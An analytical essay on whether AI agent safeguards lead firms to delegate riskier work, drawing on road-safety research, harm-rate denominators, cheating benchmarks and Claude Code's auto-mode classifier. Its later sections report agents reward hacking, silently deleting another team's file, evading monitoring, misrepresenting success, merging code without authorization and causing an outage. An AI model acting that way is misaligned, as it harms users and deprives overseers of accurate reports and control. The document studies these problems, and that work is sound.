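# Riskier delegation under AI agent safeguards: lost safety or intended benefit?

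## Why a safeguard that works can be followed by more harm

Risk compensation, which economists also call behavioral offsetting, means taking more risk because a protection has made doing so less dangerous. Most of what researchers know about it comes from road safety, where they have debated for half a century whether seat belts and better brakes lead people to drive more aggressively. The same question now arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on files, accounts, software or other systems. A firm that has made its agent safer will often give it more to do, and some of the new work will be more dangerous than the old. Some people count the damage from that work as a loss of the safety the measure promised, while others say the measure was meant to make the new work possible.

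Suppose an office worker tells an AI agent to "merge the duplicate customer records". The agent writes a command, runs it, reads the result and writes the next one, perhaps dozens of times. Any command can be wrong, and a wrong one may delete records that it should have merged. Giving the agent such a task is delegation, and it includes a choice about supervision. The worker can approve each command or leave the agent to run unattended. A safeguard is a feature that lowers the chance or the size of damage from the agent's actions. Examples include backups, sandboxes (closed-off environments from which mistakes cannot reach the real system) and automatic checks that screen commands before they run, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, measured in tasks, actions, hours or users. A firm that doubles the number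 of identical tasks doubles its exposure and should expect twice the harm, even though no single task has become riskier.

A hypothetical firm delegates 1,000 routine tasks a month to an AI agent. It keeps another 200 a month from the agent because they involve the live production database that handles customer orders, where mistakes are both likelier and more expensive. The firm then installs a safeguard that halves the chance of a loss on either kind of task, and it delegates the 200 as well.

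| | Routine tasks | Production-database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1,000 | 200 |
| Value of each task | $20 | $100 |
| Size of a loss | $500 | $2,000 |
| Chance of a loss without the safeguard | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a loss with the safeguard | 0.5% | 3% |
| Delegated without the safeguard? | Yes | No |
| Delegated with the safeguard? | Yes | Yes |

The firm is still making sensible decisions. Without the safeguard, delegating a database task would bring in $100 but cause $120 in damage on average (6% of $2,000), so it made sense not to delegate it. With the safeguard, the average damage is $60, so delegation pays. The safeguard also works, since it makes every task half as risky as it would otherwise have been. But the firm's expected losses rise from $5,000 to $14,500 a month because the agent now does work where mistakes are expensive.

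### Two readings of the same 200 tasks

On the first reading, the firm has lost safety. Somebody approved the safeguard expecting damage to fall, but it rose. The lower risk per task doesn't help a customer whose order vanished. Road safety officials tend to take this view, and their definition of adaptation reflects it. *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), a report by an expert group of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries, defined adaptation as behavior that may follow a change to the road system and that was "not intended by the initiators of the change" (quoted in Melman, 2015).

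That definition depends heavily on the firm's intention. The same 200 tasks count as adaptation if the firm bought the safeguard to cut losses on routine work, but not if it bought the safeguard to hand over its database work. The remedy is to write down the purpose beforehand. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* reports the OECD group's recommendation that evaluators state clearly both the aim of a measure and the behavior they expect in response.

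The second reading starts from the purpose of the activity. The economist Steven Levitt had joked that if drivers really undid the benefit of seat belts, the government should mount a sharp knife on every steering wheel. The blog Cafe Hayek replied in *The Significance of the "Peltzman Effect"* (2006) that banning cars would be an easier way to reduce deaths from car travel. Nobody wants that, because people want to drive quickly to see their friends and family as well as to be safe. Similarly, the firm could eliminate its losses from the agent by switching it off.

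Gossner and Picard formalize this argument in *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis*. They ask when a road safety measure makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They take the gain drivers would have had if their behavior had not changed, adjusted for their dislike of risk, and subtract the increase in insured losses caused by the change in driving. If the remainder exceeds the cost of the measure, the measure meets their standard. They don't subtract the added risk that drivers bear themselves, presumably because drivers accept it in exchange for something worth at least as much to them.

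The second reading is stronger given the inputs in the table, but it assumes, as the table does, that the firm knows the odds and bears the losses from its own mistakes. Cafe Hayek concedes that the second assumption matters for cars, because the argument changes if pedestrians and cyclists bear the harm.

### An offset is a gap between a forecast and an outcome

Before asking how large offsets are, one has to ask what people measure them against. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans set this out in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) with a simple relation:

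actual change in safety = (1 + f) × predicted change in safety

The predicted change is what engineers would expect if users behaved as before. When f is 0, the actual change matches the prediction. Between 0 and −1, changes in behavior have offset part of the gain. At −1 they have offset all of it, and below −1 the safeguard has made things worse. The offset fraction, −f, is the harm added by changed behavior divided by the harm the safeguard would have prevented had behavior stayed the same.

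Drivers partly offset a safety gain in a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman. Drivers waiting at a junction chose the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car, and the experimenters set the waiting car's acceleration high or low. Higher acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin if drivers had accepted the same gaps, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used about three quarters of the extra margin to get across sooner and kept the rest.

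Suppose the firm's security team forecast that the safeguard would halve losses, assuming the agent would keep doing 1,000 routine tasks. The damage to the database is a large offset relative to that forecast. The finance department assumed the firm would delegate all 1,200 tasks. It forecast the losses that occurred, so it sees no offset. Neither department made an arithmetic error. The security team's convention is better for measuring offsets, if only because a forecaster who includes the firm's response to the safeguard in the forecast can make any offset disappear. But that convention does not settle whether the added tasks were worth having.

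### Peltzman's seat belts

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, though Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lave and Weber with the original idea in 1970. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had required carmakers to fit safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists a belt for everyone in the car, a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. According to engineering studies, annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

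Peltzman compared the actual death rate with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the rules. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant made the estimate and could find no benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he put forward "most confidently", that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He argued that drivers weigh the time they save by driving hard, which they could spend earning, against the harm they would suffer in a crash. Belts and padding reduce that harm, he reasoned, so drivers take more risk. In the interview he described more accidents but milder ones, with driver deaths unchanged on balance. The 1975 paper differed slightly, reporting that some occupants' lives were saved but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents increased.

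He has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also said that he never opposed seat belts, and that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but dispute its size.

H. C. Joksch reconstructed Peltzman's equations in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) and found them too unstable to predict anything. This objection is serious because Peltzman's offset was the gap between a forecast and an outcome, which means little if the forecast is bad. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson rejected both the theory of driver behavior and the data. Peltzman had used death rates that combined different types of vehicles. When Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles separately and dropped proxy variables that he thought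 distorted the results, the same model pointed to fewer deaths under regulation. He found no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

Later economists mostly took positions between the two. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or none. For belts in particular, Evans put f between −0.1 and 0.2, which allows for the possibility that buckling up reminds people of crashes and makes them more careful. When Britain was debating compulsory belts, the risk researcher John Adams warned that drivers would endanger everyone else, and Parliament asked for a proper study. According to Pfafferott, the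 results after two years did not show the effect Adams feared.

The evidence is less comforting for airbags and antilock brakes. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006) studied individual drivers instead of national or state totals. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy these devices, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers were trading safety for faster trips. This is the closest the later work comes to a complete offset. But the result does not prove that the devices had no effect because, as Evans points out, researchers can only show that an effect is smaller than some amount.

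### Wilde's thermostat

Risk compensation allows for riskier behavior to offset a safeguard's benefit by any amount. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept.

Wilde compares drivers to a thermostat. When an open window cools a room, the thermostat turns on the heating until the temperature returns to its setting. Drivers likewise compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and adjust their driving until the two match. On this account, better brakes reduce risk only temporarily, and a lasting reduction requires drivers to accept less risk. In the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, under *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde imagines a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette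 smoked. If only fear for their health holds smokers back, he argues, they will smoke twice as much and each smoker's risk will be unchanged. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so smoking deaths in the population will rise. He adds that people will then cut back on other unhealthy habits, which keeps the overall death rate the same.

Wilde's theory differs from Peltzman's in what determines the accepted level of risk. For an economist, it depends on the expected loss from taking a risk, so when a safeguard reduces that loss, people may take a little more risk or a great deal more. Wilde also lets costs and benefits determine the target level, but he holds that a technical improvement doesn't change it. Suppose the target for the firm in the example is the $5,000 a month it was losing before. The safeguard cuts routine losses to $2,500. If Wilde were right, the firm would stop after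 handing over about 40 of its 200 database tasks, which add an average loss of $60 each. Instead it hands over all 200, because each is now profitable to delegate, and its losses rise well above their old level.

Wilde's side most favors the evidence from antilock brakes on taxis. Langwieder had predicted from German crash data that universal antilock brakes could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm then randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, and found no net change in the number of crashes. Drivers with the brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice. Evans, however, noticed that the crashes the brakes appeared to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, and concluded that harm had fallen, though by less than expected.

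The OECD group reviewed this literature and accepted that people adapt, but found that adaptation usually reduces the safety gain without eliminating it. It chose the neutral word "adaptation" to distance itself from Wilde's theory. Pfafferott reproduces a table from the group's report in which vehicle measures show almost every outcome. Studded tires improved safety even though drivers were shown to adapt to them. Seat belts improved safety with no proven adaptation. Drivers were also shown to adapt to antilock brakes, but no safety gain was proven. The only measure whose effect, if any, was negative was better handling and braking in cars also designed to be sporty. A fixed target level of risk would be unlikely to produce such varied results.

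### Who responds, and to what

People cannot respond to a protection they do not know about. Evans gives the example of the beams inside car doors, which most drivers have never heard of. The OECD group expected harmful adaptation to be more likely when drivers can notice a measure's effect and get direct feedback on it, when the measure lets them do new things, and when it makes them feel safer. Workers cannot respond to a nightly backup that only the IT department knows about. But an automatic check that spares a worker fifty approval requests a day meets all of the OECD group's conditions, and vendors may well advertise it as a reason to delegate more.

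A safeguard can also make people feel safer than they are. In a five-year study by Herms in 1972, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Part of the difference is that more people used the painted crosswalks, but even relative to the number of people crossing, the painted ones had about twice as many victims. Evans guesses that the paint reassured pedestrians but had no effect on drivers.

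People also respond differently. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) links safety systems in cars to more speeding tickets, using one year of Israeli records. The link held only where there were also parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of a general readiness to break rules. These are correlations, and people who like to speed may choose different cars.

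Driver assistance is the closest thing on the road to a supervised agent, because the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible and is supposed to watch. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published by Britain's Department for Transport, reviews 59 studies of such systems. Drivers using them paid less attention than drivers steering for themselves, and some picked up their phones. The supervision changes here rather than the speed, much as an office worker may stop reading the agent's commands without giving it any new tasks.

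The road evidence gives good reason to expect people to take some extra risk in response to a visible safeguard, but little reason to assume the effect will be the same size for AI agents. Better brakes let a driver go somewhat faster on the same roads, whereas a firm can move a whole class of work to an agent in an afternoon. The losses from that newly delegated work may be many times those the safeguard prevents on the old work.

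## Choosing what to divide the harm by

The firm in the example loses $12,000 a month on its newly delegated database tasks, nearly five times the $2,500 that the safeguard saves on routine ones. If we count harmful events instead of dollars, the same month has six added and five prevented, which is nearly even. The number of harmful events per task falls, so by that measure the agent has become safer.

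All of these figures come from one formula:

total harm = sum over task types of (number of tasks × chance of harm × cost of harm)

With the safeguard, the firm's total is (1,000 × 0.5% × $500) + (200 × 3% × $2,000), or $14,500. Laird's *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* describes conventional risk assessment in much the same way, as multiplying the probability of each possible event by its consequences and adding up the results. The $14,500 is an average, so the total in a real month will be higher or lower.

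Keeping the three factors separate helps because different safeguards affect different factors. An automatic check that blocks a bad command lowers the chance of harm. A backup lowers the cost because the firm can restore deleted records, but the agent still deletes just as many. A manager who counted only deletions would therefore miss the backup's benefit. Delegation changes the number of tasks, and if workers also stop reading the agent's commands, the chance of harm goes back up.

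### Five measures of one month

A harm rate is harm divided by another quantity, called the denominator. The firm could divide by the number of tasks or the value of the work, or it could report total harm without dividing. It could measure harm in events or in dollars.

| Measure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | New database tasks at which the measure becomes worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|
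| Harmful events a month | 10 | 11 | 167 |
| Harmful events per task | 1% | 0.92% | 251 |
| Losses a month | $5,000 | $14,500 | 42 |
| Losses per task | $5 | about $12 | 46 |
| Losses per dollar of task value | $0.25 | $0.36 | 72 |

At 200 new tasks, four of the five measures have worsened. If the firm had delegated only 60, its losses would have risen both in total and per task, but it would have had fewer harmful events than before and lost less per dollar of work. Total losses and losses per task worsen early because a database mistake costs four times as much as a routine one. Of the five measures, only losses per dollar of task value accounts for what the work is worth, and even it can worsen while net benefit, the value of the work minus the harm, grows.

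The offset fraction varies just as much. In events, it is 6 added divided by 5 prevented, or 120%. In dollars, it is $12,000 added divided by $2,500 prevented, or 480%. In events per task, it is 83%, because the rate should have fallen by half a percentage point but fell by less than a tenth of one. The same firm could therefore report an offset that is partial, slightly more than complete, or nearly five times the benefit, so the fraction means almost nothing without a stated unit of harm.

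Dollars are the natural unit for a firm that pays for its own mistakes. In this case, a change in dollar losses is also easier to detect than a change in the number of harmful events. These events arrive at random, so a firm that expects 10 in a month will often get 7 or 13. If they occur independently, the firm would need nearly seven years of records from before the safeguard, and as many from after it, to detect a rise from 10 to 11 a month at the usual level of statistical significance. Losses rise so steeply that a month or two of records on each side would often be enough. This advantage would disappear if a rare mistake could cost a hundred times the usual amount, because one such mistake would outweigh all the other losses in those months.

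### Every task safer, the average worse

Suppose the firm hands over 300 database tasks instead of 200. The agent now causes 5 harmful events on routine tasks and 9 on database tasks, or 14 in 1,300 tasks (1.08%). That is up from 1% before the safeguard, even though the safeguard halved the chance of a harmful event on both kinds of task.

This is a mix effect, closely related to Simpson's paradox. If the firm had kept to routine tasks, the safeguard would have cut the rate by 0.50 percentage points. Adding 300 tasks that are six times as risky as the routine ones raises it by 0.58 points. A hospital's death rate can rise in the same way when it starts accepting sicker patients, even as its care improves.

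A change in the mix of tasks can also lower the rate of harm per task without reducing total harm. Suppose the firm had never installed the safeguard but had given the agent another 1,000 trivial jobs, such as renaming files, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful event. Harmful events per task would have fallen from 1% to 0.55%, a lower rate than with the safeguard and 200 database tasks, but the number of harmful events would have risen from 10 to 11.

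To compare like with like, an analyst can report each type of task separately or apply the rates from before and after to the same mix. On the old mix of 1,000 routine tasks, the safeguard cuts events per task from 1% to 0.5%. On the new mix of 1,000 routine tasks and 200 riskier ones, it cuts them from 1.83% to 0.92%. Both comparisons correctly show that the safeguard halves the risk. But a fixed-mix rate cannot show whether people took more risk, because holding the mix fixed removes the firm's change of behavior from the calculation. Detecting that change requires the number of tasks of each type, which often isn't published.

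### One run or ten tasks

Nobody has settled what a "task" is. When the worker asks the agent to merge duplicate customer records, the agent may search for duplicates, compare them, merge them, update the attached orders and check the result. The firm could log this work as one task or five.

Suppose the firm starts logging each database job as ten tasks. The 200 jobs become 2,000 entries, each with roughly a 0.3% chance of a harmful event. The agent still causes 11 harmful events a month, but the rate drops from 0.92% to 0.37% because the log now counts 3,000 tasks. The same change would make the firm that delegated 300 database jobs look safer, lowering its rate from 1.08% to 0.35%.

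The rate of harm per run can fall without anyone cheating. A vendor may change its product so that the agent hands parts of a job to other agents, each logged as a separate run. A rise is at least as likely, since agents now take on longer jobs than they did a year ago. If one long run replaces ten short ones and the work is otherwise the same, the rate per run goes up nearly tenfold.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids part of the problem by scoring its tests at two levels. A language model monitors each run for cheating, which AISI defines as going outside a test's permitted scope or doing something the rules forbid. The monitor labels each action as well as the whole run. An agent that breaks the rules once in every 200-action run has cheated in 100% of runs and 0.5% of actions. With both figures, a reader can see how long the runs were and whether the cheating was concentrated.

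The value of the work is harder to inflate by relabeling. However many entries the firm makes in its log, it did $40,000 worth of work and lost $14,500, or about $0.36 for each dollar of work. The weakness of this measure is the valuation, because the firm may be tempted to overvalue work it has already decided to delegate.

### Tons and miners

Coal mining is the best-known case in which two reasonable denominators lead to opposite conclusions. Crouch and Wilson discussed it in their 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis*, and Laird sets out the American figures.

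| | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal produced (million tons) | 516 | 603 |
| People working daily | 483,000 | 144,000 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 |

New machinery let each miner produce about four times as much coal, so deaths per ton fell by nearly two thirds even though the risk to each remaining miner rose by more than a third. The rates imply that total deaths fell by more than half, from roughly 600 in 1950 to 250 in 1970, mainly because far fewer people worked in the mines.

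Crouch and Wilson wrote that deaths per ton suited the national point of view, "given that a certain amount of coal has to be obtained", but that a labor leader might find deaths per thousand workers more relevant. They thought a good analyst should show both measures to the decision-maker and let that person choose.

Laird objected that analysts can present only the measures they think of, and that nothing in the method of risk assessment ensures the list is complete. He also thought that Crouch and Wilson had quietly ranked the two measures by treating the total for society as the public interest and the danger to a small group as the complaint of a special interest. That is a strong moral claim to build into the choice of a denominator. The objection is fair, although Laird's statement that mining "was not getting safer" is true only of those who kept their jobs.

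Crouch and Wilson's condition matters most for AI agents. Deaths per ton is a good national measure if the country needs a fixed amount of coal, because then the method with the fewest deaths per ton also kills the fewest people overall. The firm's workload was not fixed, because the safeguard led it to delegate a fifth more tasks. Dividing by tasks or by their value assumes the firm had to delegate that extra work anyway, which leaves out the behavior in dispute.

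A customer whose orders are in the production database is in the same position as the miner. The agent used to do no work there and caused no losses, but it now causes six a month.

### Roads and juries

Road safety researchers usually divide deaths by distance traveled. Drawing on a 2010 paper by Johnston, Noland (2013) argues in *From theory to practice in road safety policy* that this misleads policymakers. Deaths per kilometer tend to fall when people drive more, so officials may conclude that they are making progress while total deaths rise. In the United States, the total was about 42,000 a year for many years before it dropped in 2008, so any growth in driving over that period made the rate look better. Similarly, the firm had 10% more harmful events but delegated 20% more tasks, so its events per task fell.

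Johnston favored targets for the total number of deaths. He thought these would lead officials to view safety "as a fundamental outcome" rather than treat deaths as a by-product to manage. Noland also mentions deaths per head of population, which can be compared with deaths from other threats to public health.

There is still a good case for the distance measure. If travel is worth having, a country should not look dangerous merely because its people travel more. A driver choosing between two roads also needs the risk per kilometer, not the national total. And the two measures don't conflict in every country. Sweden and the United Kingdom have greatly reduced harm both per head and per kilometer over 40 years.

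Dividing by exposure also works best when harm grows in proportion to exposure, and it may not. Noland discusses research by Jacobsen suggesting that walking and cycling become safer when more people do them, perhaps because drivers take more care. He adds that better paths might explain both the extra cyclists and the lower risk. Similarly, a firm that delegates more could find that harmful events per task fall because its staff learn which instructions go wrong, or rise because the same staff have more runs to watch.

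Jurors seem to give rates too little weight, whereas officials may give them too much. In *The Denominator Blindness Effect*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2002) tested 422 jury-eligible adults. When judging whether a company had been reckless, participants considered the number of accidents, but information about exposure, such as the scale of the company's operations, had no apparent influence on them. The accident rate therefore had little bearing on their judgments.

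Recklessness depends on how much care someone took, so it is an error to judge it without accounting for exposure. Suppose one company's agent causes 10 losses in 1,000 tasks and another's causes 50 in 20,000 similar tasks. The second company's risk per task is a quarter of the first's, but jurors who look only at the count would judge it more reckless. This matters for companies whose agents have many users, because they will accumulate incidents however careful they are. Jurors would not be wrong to use the count if they were asked how much damage a company's agents had done.

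### What a cheating rate leaves unknown

Most published figures on the behavior of AI agents are rates per run. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

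This design is sound for comparing models. Every model faces the same scenarios, so the mix effect cannot arise, because no model can score better by getting easier scenarios. The score corresponds to the "chance of harm" in the formula if cheating counts as harm. It does not measure the formula's number of tasks or cost of harm.

The missing number of tasks matters if people change how much they delegate in response to the score. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 tasks a month to a model that cheats 8% of the time. It then switches to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and, reassured by the lower rate, gives it 10,000 tasks a month. If the benchmark rates held for the firm's tasks, it would have 80 cheated runs a month with either model. The firm's rates may well differ, because its work is unlikely to resemble an equal mix of Gray Swan's scenarios.

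Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In a real company, this might waste an hour of someone's time or delay a release by a week, but the benchmark would add one cheated run to the score however much harm it did.

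Many readers will conclude, as Cawley (2026) does in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that such a model is a bigger worry where more is at stake. This may be true, but estimating the damage on high-stakes tasks requires knowing how many people will delegate them, as well as the cheating rate on low-stakes ones. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. AISI also treats its rates as lower bounds, since its monitor can miss cases.

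Denominators differ even among studies of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and reports that 37.1% of passes, meaning runs that reached the answer, involved cheating. He contrasts this with an American government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. His average pass rate was 41.5%, and it fell to 26.1% after he removed the cheated passes, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. The fair comparisons are therefore 15% with 0.3% and 37% with 3.4%. His conclusion that earlier audits understated the problem by an order of magnitude holds in both comparisons, though the models also differed. The share of passes is the right figure for someone who wants to know how far to trust a benchmark score. A firm deciding what to delegate would do better with the share of all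 runs, ideally including failed runs in which the agent cheated.

Rates from real use come closer to what a firm would experience. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from her own organization, Transluce. She found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%, possibly with some overlap. Some agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. People chose what to delegate in these sessions, so the rates partly reflect how cautious they were. Zhang could therefore find a higher rate next year even if agents improved, because people might give them riskier work. Sessions also vary in length, from five minutes to a whole afternoon.

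### A steady share of a growing number

Software security is a current example of a constant rate with growing exposure. Researchers give each flaw they publish an identifier in a public catalog, CVE, and AI now helps them find flaws much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far this year.

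If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, attackers exploit twice as many. The evidence so far does not support the idea that AI mostly finds flaws of no interest to attackers, which would be a reason to worry less. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirms that attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

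Whether the share has been steady depends on which exploited flaws are counted. An earlier report by VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's flaws by the end of that year. But the firm added 884 flaws to its exploited list during 2025, evidently including older ones, which is equal to 1.8% of that year's total. The share has since risen or fallen depending on which of these percentages is the starting point. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, which implies that the share fell by a third. The sources disagree about the share but agree that the number of exploited flaws rose. Google's analysts, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, counted 141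 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not compute the share. It shows published and exploited flaws side by side under the rule "Two counts, never one ratio". Its reason is that more organizations can now issue identifiers, so the number of published flaws grew partly because more people were filing them. This is the task-splitting problem at industry scale, because the denominator can grow without any change in the software. This year's share is also incomplete and will probably rise. Cornelißen gives the median gap between publication and exploitation as 80 days in the first half of 2026, so attackers have not yet had time to exploit many of the flaws published this autumn.

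Where Zero Day Clock does use rates, it tracks every flaw for the same 90 days after publication. In that period, attackers went after 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated critical and 92 of every 10,000 in the next band down. Yet 61% of the flaws they attacked were rated below critical, because far more flaws have those lower ratings. A security team that patched only critical flaws because they had the highest attack rate would leave most of the attacked flaws unpatched. The example firm would make a similar mistake if it watched only its database tasks, since nearly half of its harmful events come from routine work.

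None of these figures measures how much damage attackers did. A flaw counts as one whether attackers used it once or on a million machines.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Collections of AI incidents have the reverse problem, because they count incidents but have no total to divide the count by. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers public complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, and uses a language model to sort them by type and severity. Of the 3,607 incidents published, the model rated 79% negligible or minor, 17% significant and 3.4% (121 incidents) severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The project describes the incidents as user reports and has not verified them.

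The site does not adjust its incident count for how much people use agents. Its percentages are shares of incidents, as are the figures in its monthly severity chart from January 2025 to June 2026. A larger share of severe incidents could mean that agents are doing more damage per task, or that people have stopped posting about trivial mistakes. A doubling of reports could mean that agents have become worse, or that twice as many people are using them.

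The count also doesn't give even a rough idea of total harm, because few people post about what their agent did wrong. At Zhang's rate of 2%, about 180,000 sessions would produce 3,600 severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and programmers surely ran many times that many sessions over those 18 months. The collection can show what kinds of harm occur. Its 622 reports of destructive actions are enough to learn which kinds of task tend to precede such actions.

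The companies that sell agents could supply the missing denominator, since they know how many sessions their customers run. A single total would not be enough, because people probably delegate more demanding work now than they did in early 2025, and the mix effect would distort the trend. A useful disclosure would break down sessions by type of task and degree of supervision, and report the harmful events and their cost in each category. The firm in the example can already produce this breakdown from its own logs.

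## Comparing the safeguard with what users would otherwise have done

The firm's logs record what the agent did with the 200 database tasks, but not what would have happened to those tasks if the firm had never installed the safeguard. The example so far counts only the damage the agent caused, which assumes that the tasks caused no losses before the agent took them over. This assumption is the least favorable one for the safeguard, and it is often wrong, because somebody has to correct customer orders whether or not an agent is available.

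The baseline, the situation we compare the safeguard with, depends on what used to happen to the 200 tasks. The table lists four possibilities. In every row, the agent now does the tasks with the safeguard and loses an average of $12,000 a month on them. The last column also includes the $2,500 the firm saves on routine work. The 2% and 1.5% are assumptions, and the 6% comes from the original example.

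| What happened to the 200 tasks before | Chance of a loss | Monthly losses on them | Change in the firm's total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody did them | none | $0 | up $9,500 |
| Employees did them by hand | 2% | $8,000 | up $1,500 |
| The agent did them, and an employee carefully approved each command | 1.5% | $6,000 | up $3,500 |
| The agent did them with no checks | 6% | $24,000 | down $14,500 |

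A real safeguard will usually attract a mix of tasks from different rows. If 50 of the 200 tasks came from each row, the firm would have been losing $14,500 a month before the safeguard, the same amount it loses now.

### Work done by hand, and work nobody did

Employees also made mistakes when they did the database tasks themselves. In the example, total losses fall if they got more than about 2.4% of those tasks wrong, and few firms know their own error rate that precisely.

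According to TechTarget, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access rights, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That may be true, but it only shows that people can cause such outages too, and the comparison depends on how often they do. An employee with the same access might delete a live environment once in ten years and an agent once a year. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so a later fall in outages would not show that the agent had improved.

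When nobody did the work before, all of the agent's damage is additional. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with its AI, Claude, would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation and exploratory work, none of which sounds dangerous. In interviews, staff also said they tended to delegate work that was low-stakes or easy to check. The 27% figure rests on people's guesses about what they would have done, and it dates from August 2025, when the safeguards were weaker. A better safeguard could well change which neglected tasks people delegate.

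### What auto mode replaces

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that change something. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, replaces most of those approvals with an automatic check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. A fast first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reviews whatever the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the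 agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents auto mode as a middle path that "lets you run longer tasks with fewer interruptions" at less risk than skipping all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) states the aim as interrupting users less while still helping to prevent harm. Longer unattended tasks are therefore part of the purpose, so they would not count as adaptation under the OECD group's definition. The example firm's database work probably would, because Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

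Under the old default, users had to approve every command, but many had already loosened or turned off that requirement. According to the company's own figures from around June 2026, when auto mode was still optional, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where the agent runs nearly everything without asking. Among active command-line users, 48% had written a standing rule that allowed any shell command or something practically equivalent. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, though this is weaker evidence of careless approval than it may seem, because most commands are safe and should be approved.

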